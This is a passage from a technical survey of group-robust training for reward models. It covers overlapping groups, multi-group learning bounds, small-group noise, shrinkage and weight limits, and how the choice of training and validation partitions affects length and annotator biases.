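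Adding two-way combinations of attributes to the single-attribute groups is a useful middle course. Five attributes can be paired in ten ways, and if each attribute has four values, each pairing has 16 combinations, for a total of 160. Together with the 20 single values, they make 180 overlapping groups. These groups would reveal the failure in the two-by-two example. With 77,000 preference pairs, each two-way combination would contain about 4,800 on average. A developer who suspects only one combination can add just that one.

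Overlap makes the weights less precise. In Fodeh and colleagues' data, some examples contained labels from several groups. Training with code groups scored 79.98 on codes when each label could have its own weight. The score fell to 78.94, barely above ordinary fine-tuning, when all the labels in an example had to share the average of its groups' weights. A preference pair has only one loss, so a pair that belongs to several groups always has to use a single shared weight.

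### Matching each group's own best

Research on multi-group learning asks for more than a low worst-group loss. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, formalized the goal. Given a list of groups $\mathcal{G}$, which may overlap, and a set of benchmark models $\mathcal{H}$, find one model $f$ such that

$$L_g(f) \;\le\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L_g(h) + \epsilon \qquad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}$$

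The model must do nearly as well on each group as the best benchmark model for that group. This requirement bounds the excess loss, from the discussion of domains, on every group at once. Plain minimax training gives a weaker guarantee, because it can leave a group's loss far above that of its best benchmark model as long as some other group has a higher loss.

If the groups don't overlap, it is easy to match the best benchmark model on every group by using each group's best model for its own members. With overlap, the best models for older annotators and for safety prompts may disagree about a pair that belongs to both groups. A single model can still match both if the loss is an average over examples, as a reward model's loss is, because a model that predicted the true probability of every choice would do at least as well as any benchmark on every group. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms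 for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) points out that such a model may have to come from outside the benchmark set. For example, if the benchmarks are straight lines and two overlapping groups are best fit by different lines, no single line can match the best fit on both.

One of their algorithms builds such a solution as a list of rules. It starts with one benchmark model for everyone. Whenever another benchmark does clearly better on some group, the algorithm puts a new rule at the front of the list, assigning that model to the group's members. It stops when no such improvement remains. A more complicated algorithm by Tosh and Hsu has a better guarantee, in which the gap to each group's best shrinks roughly as

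$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{H}|\,|\mathcal{G}|)}{n_g}}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. The number of groups appears only inside the logarithm. Suppose $\log|\mathcal{H}|$ is 100. Going from 20 groups to 1,024 raises the bound by about 2% for a group of a given size. Making a group 100 times smaller raises it tenfold. In theory, then, a long list of groups is cheap, and the expense comes from small ones.

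*A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) proves the tightest bounds so far. Its sharpest results are for the case where every group has a benchmark that makes no errors. In that case, the error on a group chosen without looking at the training data can shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the size of the whole sample, but a guarantee for all groups at once can require the slower rate of $\log n / n$. Neither rate applies to preference labels, which are too noisy for any model to predict every choice correctly.

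The theory also assumes that the model's input determines which groups an example belongs to. Prompt domains meet this condition. Annotator groups meet it only if the reward model receives the annotator's group as an input. Signed length groups can't meet it, since they depend on the label. The best model for bias-conflicting pairs always picks the shorter response, while the best model for bias-aligned pairs always picks the longer one, so no single reward model can come close to the best performance on both groups.

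Rothblum and Yona also warn that the guarantee is only as good as the groups on the list, and that someone who wanted to disadvantage a group could remove the features that define it.

### Guarantees for groups of users

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) apply this idea to preference data in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. For a single prompt with a fixed list of candidate responses, they learn how often to give each response to each kind of user, without training a reward model. The training data contains one comparison from each user, along with the user's group memberships. $K$ overlapping groups can produce as many as $2^K$ combinations of memberships, so learning separately for each combination would leave little data for each.

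GLHF keeps one set of response probabilities for each group. A user receives a weighted mixture of the probabilities for all the groups they belong to. After each comparison, the method updates every group that contains the user. The error for a group depends on how many users it contains and only weakly on the number of groups.

They measure success by distortion. For each group, this is the average benefit from the best fixed response probabilities divided by the average benefit from the learned ones, so 1 means that the method matches the group's best and higher values are worse. If users choose between responses according to a Bradley-Terry model, then with enough data every group's distortion is at most about

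$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{e^\beta + 1}{e^\beta - 1}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. For $\beta = 4$, this is 2.07. The bound gets worse as choices become more reliable, which seems backwards. But if people always choose what they like better, their choices show nothing about how much better they like it, and a method that sees only choices can't tell a mild preference from a strong one. If a group's members share a favourite response that the method is allowed to give every time, the distortion approaches 1.

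In practice, GLHF did much better than the bound. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They turned the ratings into simulated comparisons and tested the result on people left out of training. The next table gives the distortion for the worst-off group when people always choose the option they rated higher. The second column comes from a similar test on six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", rated by a language model playing different personas.

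| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with all groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Each option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

(Nash learning looks for response probabilities that no alternative beats in a vote of the whole population.)

The first two rows use the same algorithm, so the difference between them comes from knowing the groups. Serving all four coffees equally often was better for the worst-off group than either method that ignored groups, because those methods raised average satisfaction at the expense of some groups. Giving all six answers equally often did badly on the sky question because two of them were wrong.

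The comparison doesn't include worst-group training, and the baselines couldn't give different users different responses. The guarantee covers only the listed groups, so older coffee experts could still do badly even if older people and coffee experts both do well on average. Finally, the method requires each user's group memberships when it responds. A reward model that gives a response the same score for every user can't use that information.

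## Groups too small to learn from reliably

A group of 50 preference pairs can have a high loss purely by chance. In a large dataset, its pairs come up so rarely during training that each one has to change the model a lot. A large model can also memorize all 50.

### When the worst group is only unlucky

If a reward model's true rate of agreement with the annotators is 70% in each of 20 groups of 50 pairs, its measured accuracy will still vary between groups by chance. A measurement on 50 pairs has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 50}$, or 6.5 percentage points. The lowest of 20 measurements is on average about 1.87 standard errors below the true value, so the worst group should have a measured accuracy near 58%, and the best near 82%. With 200 groups of this size, the lowest would be only a little above 50%.

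Minimax training adjusts the model to this gap even though it is due to chance. Suppose the model scores the better response higher by the same amount $v$ in every pair, and annotators in every group choose the better response 70% of the time. Training on the average loss sets $v$ to $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. In the unluckiest group, annotators chose the better response in only 29 of the 50 pairs. That group has the highest loss at any positive $v$, so minimax training fits it alone and sets $v$ to $\log(0.58/0.42)$, or 0.32. This lowers the worst group's training loss from 0.71 to 0.68 but raises the loss on new pairs from 0.61 to 0.64 in every group, including the one that received the extra weight.

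The step-by-step algorithm shifts weight to the unluckiest group gradually. With a step size of 0.01 and scores that stay the same, that group's weight would grow from 5% to about 12% in one pass through these 1,000 pairs and to about 37% in three, so stopping after one pass limits this shift.

When groups differ in size, chance affects the small ones most. The standard error for a group of 5,000 pairs is a tenth of that for a group of 50. If a developer ranks groups by loss, the smallest ones will tend to appear at the top and bottom.

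### Rare pairs with very large gradients

In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, a group of 50 comes up about once in 1,000 steps. The training step described earlier compensates by multiplying the pair's gradient by $N/N_g = 1{,}000$, and then by the group's weight. If 20 groups have equal weights, a pair from this group counts 50 times as much as in ordinary training, while a pair from a group of 2,500 counts the same. The average over many steps is correct, but the model gets one large update from this group about every 1,000 steps, and the direction of that update depends on one annotator's choice on one prompt.

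The same factor affects the group weights even more, because it appears in an exponent in their update. With a step size of 0.01 and a loss of 0.69, one pair multiplies its group's weight by $e^{6.9}$, or about 1,000. The group goes from 5% to 98% of the total weight in one step, and that pair's gradient is then multiplied by about 980. A step size of 0.0001 prevents this, but it makes the weights of the other groups change very slowly. Over a full pass, a large group whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's would increase its weight relative to the other's by a factor of only 1.6.

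Ramesh and colleagues include this effect in their convergence proof, which assumes a convex loss. The mean squared size of the gradient can be as large as $N/\min_g N_g$ times its usual limit, and the bound on the error grows with the square root of that ratio. A ratio of 1,000 makes the bound about 32 times larger, and reducing the bound to its original size takes 1,000 times as many steps.

The ratio drops out of Ramesh and colleagues' bound if the algorithm first picks a group uniformly at random and then a pair from that group, though the bound still depends on the number of groups. The researchers nevertheless recommend drawing groups in proportion to their size, because they consider this the most numerically stable of the schemes they studied.

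### Memorizing a few people's choices

Sampling groups with equal probability also means repeating the few pairs in a small group. In 50,000 steps with 20 groups, the algorithm would draw from the group of 50 about 2,500 times, so the model would see each of its pairs about 50 times. A large reward model can memorize these labels, and showing each pair once with 50 times the gradient carries a similar risk. As the model memorizes them, the group's training loss and weight both fall, so the training log looks like a success even if the model is no better on new pairs from the group.

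Sagawa and colleagues measured this kind of gap in their bird classifier. Even with a strong penalty on large parameters, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new photographs than on training photographs for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. With the standard penalty, group DRO classified every training photograph correctly but only 76.9% of the worst group's new photographs.

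Small groups also make it hard to tell whether training has worked. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of correcting image classifiers, including group DRO, when data is scarce. They found that choosing between models and tuning their settings became unreliable because the validation set had so few minority examples. They argue that earlier evaluations often had plenty of these examples, and so overestimated how well the methods would work in practice. If a developer holds out 10% of a 50-pair group for validation, accuracy on that group is measured on only five pairs, and each one changes it by 20 points.

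The number of pairs can also overstate how much a group's data reveals about its population. Fifty pairs from two annotators carry less information than 50 pairs from 50 annotators, because each person has habits that affect all their choices. Survey statisticians express this as an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs per annotator and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on two pairs from the same annotator. If $\rho$ is 0.1, then 50 pairs from two annotators are worth about 15 independent ones. Further pairs from the same two people would never bring the total above 20. If all 20 groups in the example came from two annotators each, the lowest accuracy would be expected near 48%, not 58%.

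### Guarantees that depend on the smallest group

In several proofs, the guarantee for every group depends on the size of the smallest one, $n_{\min}$. Jian and Yang prove that, for their version of DPO, the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones is at most proportional to $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many pairs in the smallest group.

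The bound holds when training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features of limited size, and when the differences between chosen and rejected responses cover every direction in feature space under any group weights the method allows. It also grows with the number of features, so it is nearly uninformative with several thousand features and 50 pairs.

The fairness certificate that Choi and colleagues prove for FARO concerns reward models directly. It limits the gap between groups by a sum of three terms. Two of them come from imperfect optimization and shrink with more computation. The third is of order

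$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Choi and colleagues point out that reducing this term requires more balanced data collection. The certificate applies to the average of the models from all the training rounds, and it assumes that each round comes close to the best model for the current fairness penalties.

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, prove a related result for classifiers trained with group DRO and tuned on a validation set. They compare the classifier's true worst-group loss with that of any reference classifier. The difference is limited by several terms, including

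$$\sqrt{\frac{\log G}{n_{\min}^{\text{train}}}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log G}{n_{\min}^{\text{val}}}}$$

where $G$ is the number of groups. The smallest group therefore matters twice, once in the training data and once in the validation data. The proof assumes a convex, bounded loss that cannot change too abruptly, along with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large parameters and one of strength $\eta$ on uneven group weights.

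These penalties add an error of order $\lambda + \eta$, but they reduce another error of order $1/(\lambda \eta\, n_{\min}^{\text{train}})$. The two errors balance best when both penalties are proportional to $n_{\min}^{-1/3}$. If the smallest group is 1,000 times smaller, the penalties should be about ten times stronger.

All three results are upper limits, so a small group can do much less harm than they allow. In the multi-group algorithm by Tosh and Hsu, the bound for each group depends on that group's own size, so a small group doesn't loosen the bounds for the others.

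### Merging groups and setting a minimum size

The simplest remedy is to merge groups. Combining the 20 groups five at a time gives four groups of 250 pairs each and raises the lowest accuracy expected by chance from 58% to 67%. But merging also makes real failures harder to see. If one original group had a true accuracy of 50% and the other four in its merged group had 70%, the merged group would be at 66%, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation.

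The developer should merge a small group with one on which the same bias raises the loss. Suppose a partition crosses domain with signed length, and there are too few legal pairs in which the shorter response won. The developer should merge these with medical pairs in which the shorter response won, because a length bias raises the loss on both. Merging them with the legal pairs in which the longer response won would hide the bias. The developer should also choose the merges before looking at the group losses, since choosing them by measured loss would let chance influence the partition again.

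The same arithmetic can give a minimum group size. With 20 equal groups and a true accuracy of 70%, each group needs about 800 pairs to keep the expected chance shortfall of the lowest measured accuracy to three points. The minimum should apply to the effective sample size, so that 800 pairs from two prolific annotators don't qualify. Smaller groups can stay in an average-loss term, but the worst-group loss then no longer protects them.

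### Adjusting the loss for group size

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy gives small groups more attention, not less. They add a term to each group's training loss that grows as the group gets smaller:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left( L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. The reasoning is that the model does worse on new examples from small groups than its training loss suggests, so it has to fit those groups more closely in training to do as well on them later as on larger groups.

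On the bird photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose only 1.1 points, probably because the gaps between training and test accuracy varied less there. The best value of $C$ for the birds was 2. With $C = 4$, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse.

The adjustment has no effect in the 20-group example, because it adds the same amount to every group. When group sizes differ, it can make the effects of chance worse. With $C = 2$, a group of 50 pairs gets an extra 0.28 and a group of 5,000 gets 0.03, a difference larger than most real gaps between preference groups. Fitting a small group more closely makes sense for rare photographs if their labels are reliable, but with 50 contested preferences it mostly means memorizing them.

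Shrinkage works in the opposite direction by moving each group's loss towards that of a larger parent group:

$$\tilde{L}_g = \frac{n_g L_g + k L_{\text{parent}}}{n_g + k}$$

The parent of "older annotators judging legal prompts" might be all legal prompts. Using the constant $k$ is like adding $k$ extra pairs from the parent to the group. A good value for $k$ is the variance of the loss within a group divided by the variance of the true mean losses across groups. If the groups barely differ, $k$ is large and the parent's mean loss gets most of the weight.

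In the 20-group example, the parent is the whole dataset. Chance alone should give the group losses a standard deviation of 0.055, which is about what the developer would observe. This suggests that the groups don't really differ and that their losses should be shrunk completely to the parent's, which is the same as average training. But 20 groups are too few to rule out small differences, so a cautious developer might choose $k = 150$, which allows for real differences with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Each group's own loss then gets a quarter of the weight in its adjusted loss.

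| Training objective | Lead of the better response | Training loss, worst group | Loss on new pairs, every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.85 | 0.713 | 0.611 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.32 | 0.680 | 0.642 |
| Worst-group loss after shrinkage | 0.71 | 0.698 | 0.613 |

Shrinkage removes nearly all the harm, but it also makes real failures in small groups look smaller. If the true loss of a 50-pair group is 0.10 above its parent's, the adjusted loss is only 0.025 above it. For a group of 1,000 pairs with the same true gap, the adjusted loss would be 0.087 above the parent's, so shrinkage gives more weight to failures when there is enough data to confirm them.

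### Limiting the group weights

All the groups in this example have the same size, so shrinking their losses gives the same objective as mixing the average loss with the worst-group loss. Ramesh and colleagues propose this compromise and write the effective weight of group $g$ as $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi q_g$, where $\mu_g$ is a fixed weight, $q_g$ is the weight that minimax training chooses and $\chi$ lies between 0 and 1. A small $\chi$ keeps every group close to its fixed weight. With $\chi = 0.25$ and equal fixed weights, the mixture matches the last row of the table.

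Jian and Yang limit the group weights directly by keeping them within a chosen total variation distance of the groups' shares in the training data, which limits the total weight that can move. A tiny group can still get far too much influence. With a limit of 0.1, a group with 0.1% of the data can reach 10.1% of the weight, about 100 times its share. Limiting the ratio of weight to data share is safer for tiny groups. If no group's weight may exceed ten times its share, this group gets at most 1% of the weight, although that may be too little to correct a real failure.

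A penalty on group weights can also pull them in an unhelpful direction. The penalty Shen and colleagues use favours equal weights for all groups, regardless of size. With 20 groups, it pulls the group with 0.1% of the data towards 5% of the weight. Strengthening the penalty would prevent extreme weights but would not bring that group's weight back to 0.1%.

Shen and colleagues tuned this penalty on validation data and used test sets in which the contents of some groups also changed. On celebrity photographs, their method reached 77.0% accuracy on the worst group, against 59.2% for ordinary group DRO. For online comments, worst-group accuracy was 57.9% against 34.8%, but average accuracy fell from 87.8% to 79.1%. The penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because the method also fits most of the network to the validation data.

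### Borrowing from other groups and collecting more data

Developers who train a separate reward model for each group can have the models share a layer. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the error bound for each group then depends on the size of the whole dataset, $N$, instead of the group's own size. For a group of 50 in a dataset of 50,000, this would make the bound roughly 32 times smaller. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features and that every group's preferences are a mixture of the same few traits.

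The bound is too optimistic for very small groups. How much each trait counts for a group still has to be estimated from that group's own pairs. With no pairs, it could not be estimated, yet the bound would be the same. Sharing also has a drawback once a group has enough data of its own, as the mathematics task showed.

Collecting more data addresses the shortage directly. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that chooses which groups to sample next. The number of new examples it can request may change each round, for instance because only a few expert annotators are free. It picks one group at random according to the current group weights, then fills the remaining places uniformly at random from the other groups. The first choice favors groups with high loss, and the others keep the estimates for the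 remaining groups up to date.

To bring the optimization error below $\epsilon$ with $m$ groups, the method needs on the order of $m \log(m)/\epsilon^2$ examples. Ignoring the constant, 20 groups and an error of 0.05 require about 24,000 examples, or an average of 1,200 per group. If annotators instead received prompts in their natural proportions, they would have to label 1.2 million examples to get 1,200 from a group that makes up 0.1% of prompts.

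Bai and colleagues assume that the average loss in each group is convex, that individual losses lie between 0 and 1, and that fresh examples from any group are always available. A developer can usually get more prompts from a rare domain, but recruiting annotators from a small community may be slow and expensive. Developers can't request pairs in which the shorter response wins, but signed length groups are rarely small.

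### Does merging hide the people who need protection?

A minimum group size affects minorities first. If a developer merges 50 pairs from speakers of a rare dialect into a group of 5,000, worst-group training can no longer adjust for those speakers specifically, which seems to defeat the purpose of the method.

But keeping the 50 pairs as a separate group helps the model fit those recorded choices more than it helps the dialect's speakers. In the 20-group example, the group with the extra weight did worse on new pairs than it would have under average training. If the pairs come from two people, the model may learn their habits and apply them to everyone who uses the dialect.

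The objection is stronger for measurement. If the results no longer show the small group separately, nobody will notice that the model may be failing it or that it has too little data. A developer can merge groups for training and still report each original group separately, with its size, number of annotators and margin of error. For an accuracy of 58% on 50 independent pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 71%, so the model could be no better than chance for this group or as accurate as it is for any other.

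About 120 new, independent pairs are enough to distinguish a true accuracy of 58% from one of 70% about four times out of five. The pairs have to be new because the group was singled out for scoring worst on the old ones. If accuracy on the new pairs is still low, the developer has good reason to give the group its own place in the partition and collect enough pairs to train on. If it rises to about 70%, merging the group for training does its members little harm.

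## Comparing partitions on the same data

Annotator groups, prompt domains and length groups are all ways to divide the same preference pairs, so a developer can compare them before training. As a hypothetical example, a dataset has 10,000 pairs, and the two responses in each pair differ in length.

| Partition | Group | Pairs | Longer response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt domain | Chat | 6,000 | 68% |
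| | Code | 2,500 | 55% |
| | Safety | 1,500 | 40% |
| Annotator | Group A | 5,500 | 61% |
| | Group B | 4,500 | 60% |
| Signed length | Bias-aligned | 6,055 | 100% |
| | Bias-conflicting | 3,945 | 0% |

The next table shows how much each partition can change the overall share of pairs in which the longer response won. It also gives the length weight $w$ that two simple reward models would learn. One model uses only which response is longer. The other also uses the domain, so it can have a different length weight for each domain.

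| Groups in training | Share within reach | $w$, length only | $w$ in chat | $w$ in code | $w$ in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average loss) | 60.55% | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.20 | −0.41 |
| Annotator | 60–61% | 0.41 | about 0.75 | about 0.20 | about −0.41 |
| Domain | 40–68% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.20 | −0.41 |
| Signed length | 0–100% | 0 | 0.32 | −0.23 | −0.84 |
| Domain and signed length | 0–100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
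| Signed length in chat only | 0–100% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.41 |

(The last three columns assume that the two annotator groups behave almost alike in every domain, and that every domain keeps some weight during training.)

Grouping by annotator hardly changes anything. If a language model is trained on the length-only scores with a drift penalty of 0.1, its odds of writing a long answer rather than a short one grow 58-fold instead of 73-fold. Best-of-N selection wouldn't change, because the longest response scores highest under any positive length weight.

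The domain partition completely removes the length-only model's bias. It could not do so in the earlier example because both domains were above one half. Here, safety is below one half and the other two domains are above it, so some mixture is exactly balanced, such as two thirds code and one third safety.

But this depends on length being related to quality in the same way in every domain. Short responses may be preferred in the safety data because they are refusals, which is not evidence that long chat answers are padded. A reward model that can distinguish the domains learns a separate length preference for each, and changing the domain weights alters neither preference.

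Safety data doesn't always favour short responses. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, but not necessarily safer. If the longer response were preferred in 60% of the example's safety pairs instead of 40%, no mixture of domains could bring that share below 55%, and the length-only model would still put a weight of 0.20 on length.

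Signed length groups reduce the length weight in chat, but they also push the other two domains towards short responses, as in the earlier example with requests for detail. If the length preference is a bias only in chat, the last row of the table is the best choice.

### A partial test with DPO

No published study appears to have trained one reward model by minimax under two of these families. The closest is *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), which used DPO, grouped the data by annotator, and measured biases towards features of the text.

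The first dataset, MultiPref, has 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators, who tended to prefer longer responses. Ordinary DPO lengthened a small language model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, and Group DRO, with each annotator as a group, lengthened them to 390. An 8-billion-parameter model's answers went from 310 tokens to 378 with ordinary DPO and 381 with Group DRO. As in the invented dataset, grouping by annotator did not reduce a bias that the annotators shared.

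Their second dataset had a planted bias. Every response ended with a signature, and sixty simulated annotators in three classes favoured some first names over others. All three classes favoured names coded as women's. Two classes favoured names coded as black, and the third disfavoured them. Group DRO used the three classes as its groups.

| Model and type of name | Starting model | Ordinary DPO | Group DRO | Bias removed, in log-odds |
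|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, woman-coded | 0.498 | 0.964 | 0.927 | 23% |
| 0.5B, black-coded | 0.517 | 0.991 | 0.941 | 42% |
| 8B, woman-coded | 0.465 | 0.967 | 0.945 | 15% |
| 8B, black-coded | 0.521 | 0.986 | 0.904 | 48% |

The middle columns give the probability that the language model signs with such a name. Group DRO removed only 4 to 18% of the shift in probability, and Ferrara and colleagues conclude that it does not remove the bias. The last column gives the reduction recalculated in log-odds, which are closer to what preference training adjusts, since DPO's implicit reward is a multiple of a log-probability ratio. On that scale, group DRO removed two to three times as much of the bias when the classes disagreed, which fits the arithmetic. The names were still far from balanced.

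Ferrara and colleagues' own method adds one number per annotator, or one shared by all annotators, to account for how much they favour the feature. It removed 81 to 95% of the planted shift and about half of the lengthening on MultiPref. The method needs no groups, only a feature that software can read from the response, and they note that the same term could be added to a reward model's loss.

### From a failure to a partition

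A developer should first specify which pairs the reward model gets wrong and what it should do instead. "The model scores long answers higher" is not specific enough, because those answers may deserve higher scores.

Preference labels alone can't separate the reward for a feature from a bias towards it that all annotators share. Ferrara and colleagues proved that if the reward for a feature rises by some amount and every annotator's bias towards it falls by the same amount, the predicted choices stay the same. The developer therefore needs outside evidence, such as pairs of responses that differ in style but not in quality.

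Ranking the suspected attributes first can help. BiasReducer, the method by Liu and colleagues that edits a reward model's final layer, ranks attributes without preference labels. It measures how strongly the rewards on a new dataset vary with each attribute and how much correcting for that attribute would change them. A high rank means that the attribute matters to the rewards, but it may be one that should matter.

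If the suspicion comes from a gap between groups, the developer should check that the gap is not due to chance. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) did this before applying a worst-group objective to 24 groups defined by each question's language, apparent expertise and tone. Differences between questions that signalled low and high expertise were larger than in any of 1,000 random relabellings. On one of its two datasets, however, colloquial and formal questions did not differ significantly on any of three quality measures. A test like this can rule out a useless attribute, but a real gap doesn't mean its groups are the right ones to train on.

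The developer next checks whether group weights can change the failure by computing the share of pairs in each group that show the failure, as in the first table. If the shares are nearly equal, the partition can't help. Even if they differ, the weights may have no effect on a reward model that can recognize each group from the text and fit it separately.

Three further checks concern the groups themselves:

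1. Do their labels conflict? Some pairs need labels from several people. If annotators agree much more often within their own group than across groups, the groups probably want different things.
2. Do their irreducible losses differ? If so, the developer should subtract a reference loss.
3. Are they large enough? In the invented dataset, crossing domain with signed length leaves 600 pairs in the smallest group, which is workable only if they come from many annotators.

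The table below matches common failures to the groups that could correct them.

| Failure | Groups to train on | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Length bias of similar strength everywhere | Signed length | Are the longer responses actually better? |
| Length bias in some domains, or in opposite directions | Signed length within the affected domains | Does each new group have enough pairs? |
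| One domain learned less well than it could be | Prompt domain, with a reference loss | Was the reference model well trained on that domain? |
| Dangerous requests hidden among ordinary ones | The kind of response the prompt calls for | Can a classifier find these requests reliably? |
| Too little influence for annotators who share the majority's standards | Annotator group | Is a shortcut causing the gap instead? |
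| Annotator groups with opposite preferences | None; give the model the user's group, or train separate reward models | Would a compromise response satisfy both? |
| Random or careless labels | None; remove or relabel the pairs | Do repeated labels agree? |
| Annotators reward the wrong quality | None; collect labels from people who can judge it | Do experts choose differently? |
| Cause unknown | None, for now | What do the model's errors have in common? |

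*Preferred, Not Safer* describes preference data that rewarded the wrong quality. The responses that won more comparisons tended to score worse on the safety-critical parts of a clinical rubric. A reward model with a low loss on every group of those pairs would therefore tend to favor the less safe responses in every group.

Once a partition has passed these checks, the developer can train with it, alongside an average-loss model on the same data for comparison.

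### The groups used for tuning

Training requires a step size, a stopping point and perhaps a penalty on the group weights. Developers usually try several settings and keep the model that does best on validation data. If they judge models by worst-group loss, they must also choose groups for validation, and that choice can cancel the effect of the partition used in training.

Suppose a developer trains the domain-recognizing model on the invented dataset, with chat split by signed length. The split removes the length weight in chat and raises the chat loss from 0.63 to 0.69, while code stays at 0.69 and safety at 0.67. To three decimals, the worst-domain loss is 0.693 for this corrected model and 0.688 for the biased, average-loss model. A developer who selects by worst-domain loss or average loss would therefore keep the biased model. If the validation groups also split chat by signed length,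 the worst-group loss is 0.69 for the corrected model and 1.14 for the biased one.

The same choice arises for methods that train without group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares many ways of making classifiers robust, including some that don't use group labels in training. It selected the final model for every method by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels.

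Alloula and colleagues measured how much this matters by training models with Just Train Twice and changing only the groups used to pick the final model. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary classifier, finds the examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. As before, $Y$ is the label, $A$ is the shortcut and $S$ is the second attribute. The figures are AUC on unbiased test data.

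| Selection criterion | Digits | X-rays | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, for comparison | 0.792 | 0.740 | 0.805 |
| Overall validation accuracy | 0.925 | 0.734 | 0.786 |
| Groups based on $S$ | 0.890 | 0.791 | 0.786 |
| Groups based on $A$ | 0.890 | 0.695 | 0.786 |
| Groups based on $A$ and $Y$ | 0.925 | 0.791 | 0.831 |
| Groups based on $A$, $S$ and $Y$ | 0.922 | 0.682 | 0.831 |

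On the X-rays, changing only the validation groups moved the result from well above ordinary training to well below it. Groups based on $A$, $S$ and $Y$ were the best overall for training but the worst for selection on this dataset. The X-ray dataset was the smallest, so some of its eight validation groups probably contained very few images. On a fourth dataset of celebrity photographs, the choice of validation groups made little difference.

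Other work suggests that performance on the single worst group is an unreliable criterion for tuning when data is scarce. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) tuned multi-group learning methods by worst-group loss and by total loss. With 26,000 training examples, tuning by worst-group loss improved the worst group. With 260, it could make performance worse, and total loss was often the safer criterion. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that selecting by the average accuracy of the three worst groups, rather than by the worst group alone, gave better worst-group accuracy at test time on image datasets with many groups. In one such setting, even ordinary accuracy was a slightly better criterion.

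A reasonable rule for a reward model is to tune on the groups used in training, after merging any that are too small to measure. The developer should also state which groups they used, since a result described as "no groups needed" may have depended on them.

### Scoring under partitions not used in training

A low loss on the training groups shows that minimax training achieved its objective. Groups that were not used in training or tuning make it easier to see whether the training fixed the failure or caused another.

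*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness under Latent Heterogeneity* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a useful model for such a test, although its method, ROME, predicts numbers such as crime rates rather than preferences. ROME learns its own overlapping groups from sensitive attributes, then trains on a mixture of 95% average loss and 5% worst-group loss. The researchers evaluated it on three datasets, with three sets of subgroups for each, and did not use those subgroups as training labels.

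The next table shows the worst subgroup's mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, on data about crime in American communities. The subgroups come from splitting the communities at the median of each of two population shares. ROME-S forms its groups from the sensitive attributes alone, while ROME-AS uses all the attributes. Fair regression is an existing method that limits the loss on predefined groups.

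| Subgroups based on | Ordinary network | Fair regression | ROME-S | ROME-AS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic and young residents | 32.6 | 29.8 | 28.7 | 27.1 |
| Black and Hispanic residents | 41.8 | 37.9 | 40.7 | 36.9 |
| Black and young residents | 38.5 | 36.0 | 33.9 | 31.9 |

(None of these models uses the sensitive attributes directly to predict the outcome.)

ROME-AS did best under all three definitions. ROME-S beat fair regression under two and lost clearly under the third, so a paper that reported only one set of subgroups could have ranked either method higher. The metric also matters. For the same subgroups of Black and Hispanic residents, ROME-S had a worst-group $R^2$ of 0.20, while fair regression's was almost zero.

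The comparison is limited because the researchers trained and tuned fair regression on the subgroups in the first row, so only the other two rows test it on unfamiliar groups. All three group definitions also draw on the same few demographic attributes. A similar test for reward models should train and evaluate on different families of groups, for example by training a model on length groups and scoring it by annotator and by domain.

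The results would form a grid, with one row for each way of training and one column for each partition used for scoring. The rows should include training on average loss and training on a random partition. If random groups help as much as the chosen ones, the choice of partition doesn't explain the improvement. This could happen because robust training can lower the loss in every group. On the largest language model Fodeh and colleagues trained, their version of group DRO gave lower validation loss than ordinary fine-tuning in all nine broad groups.

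At least one column should use a different dataset. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a length correction on RewardBench 2, which had not been used to fit the correction. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44 on one reward model and did not change significantly on two others.

### Scoring after optimization

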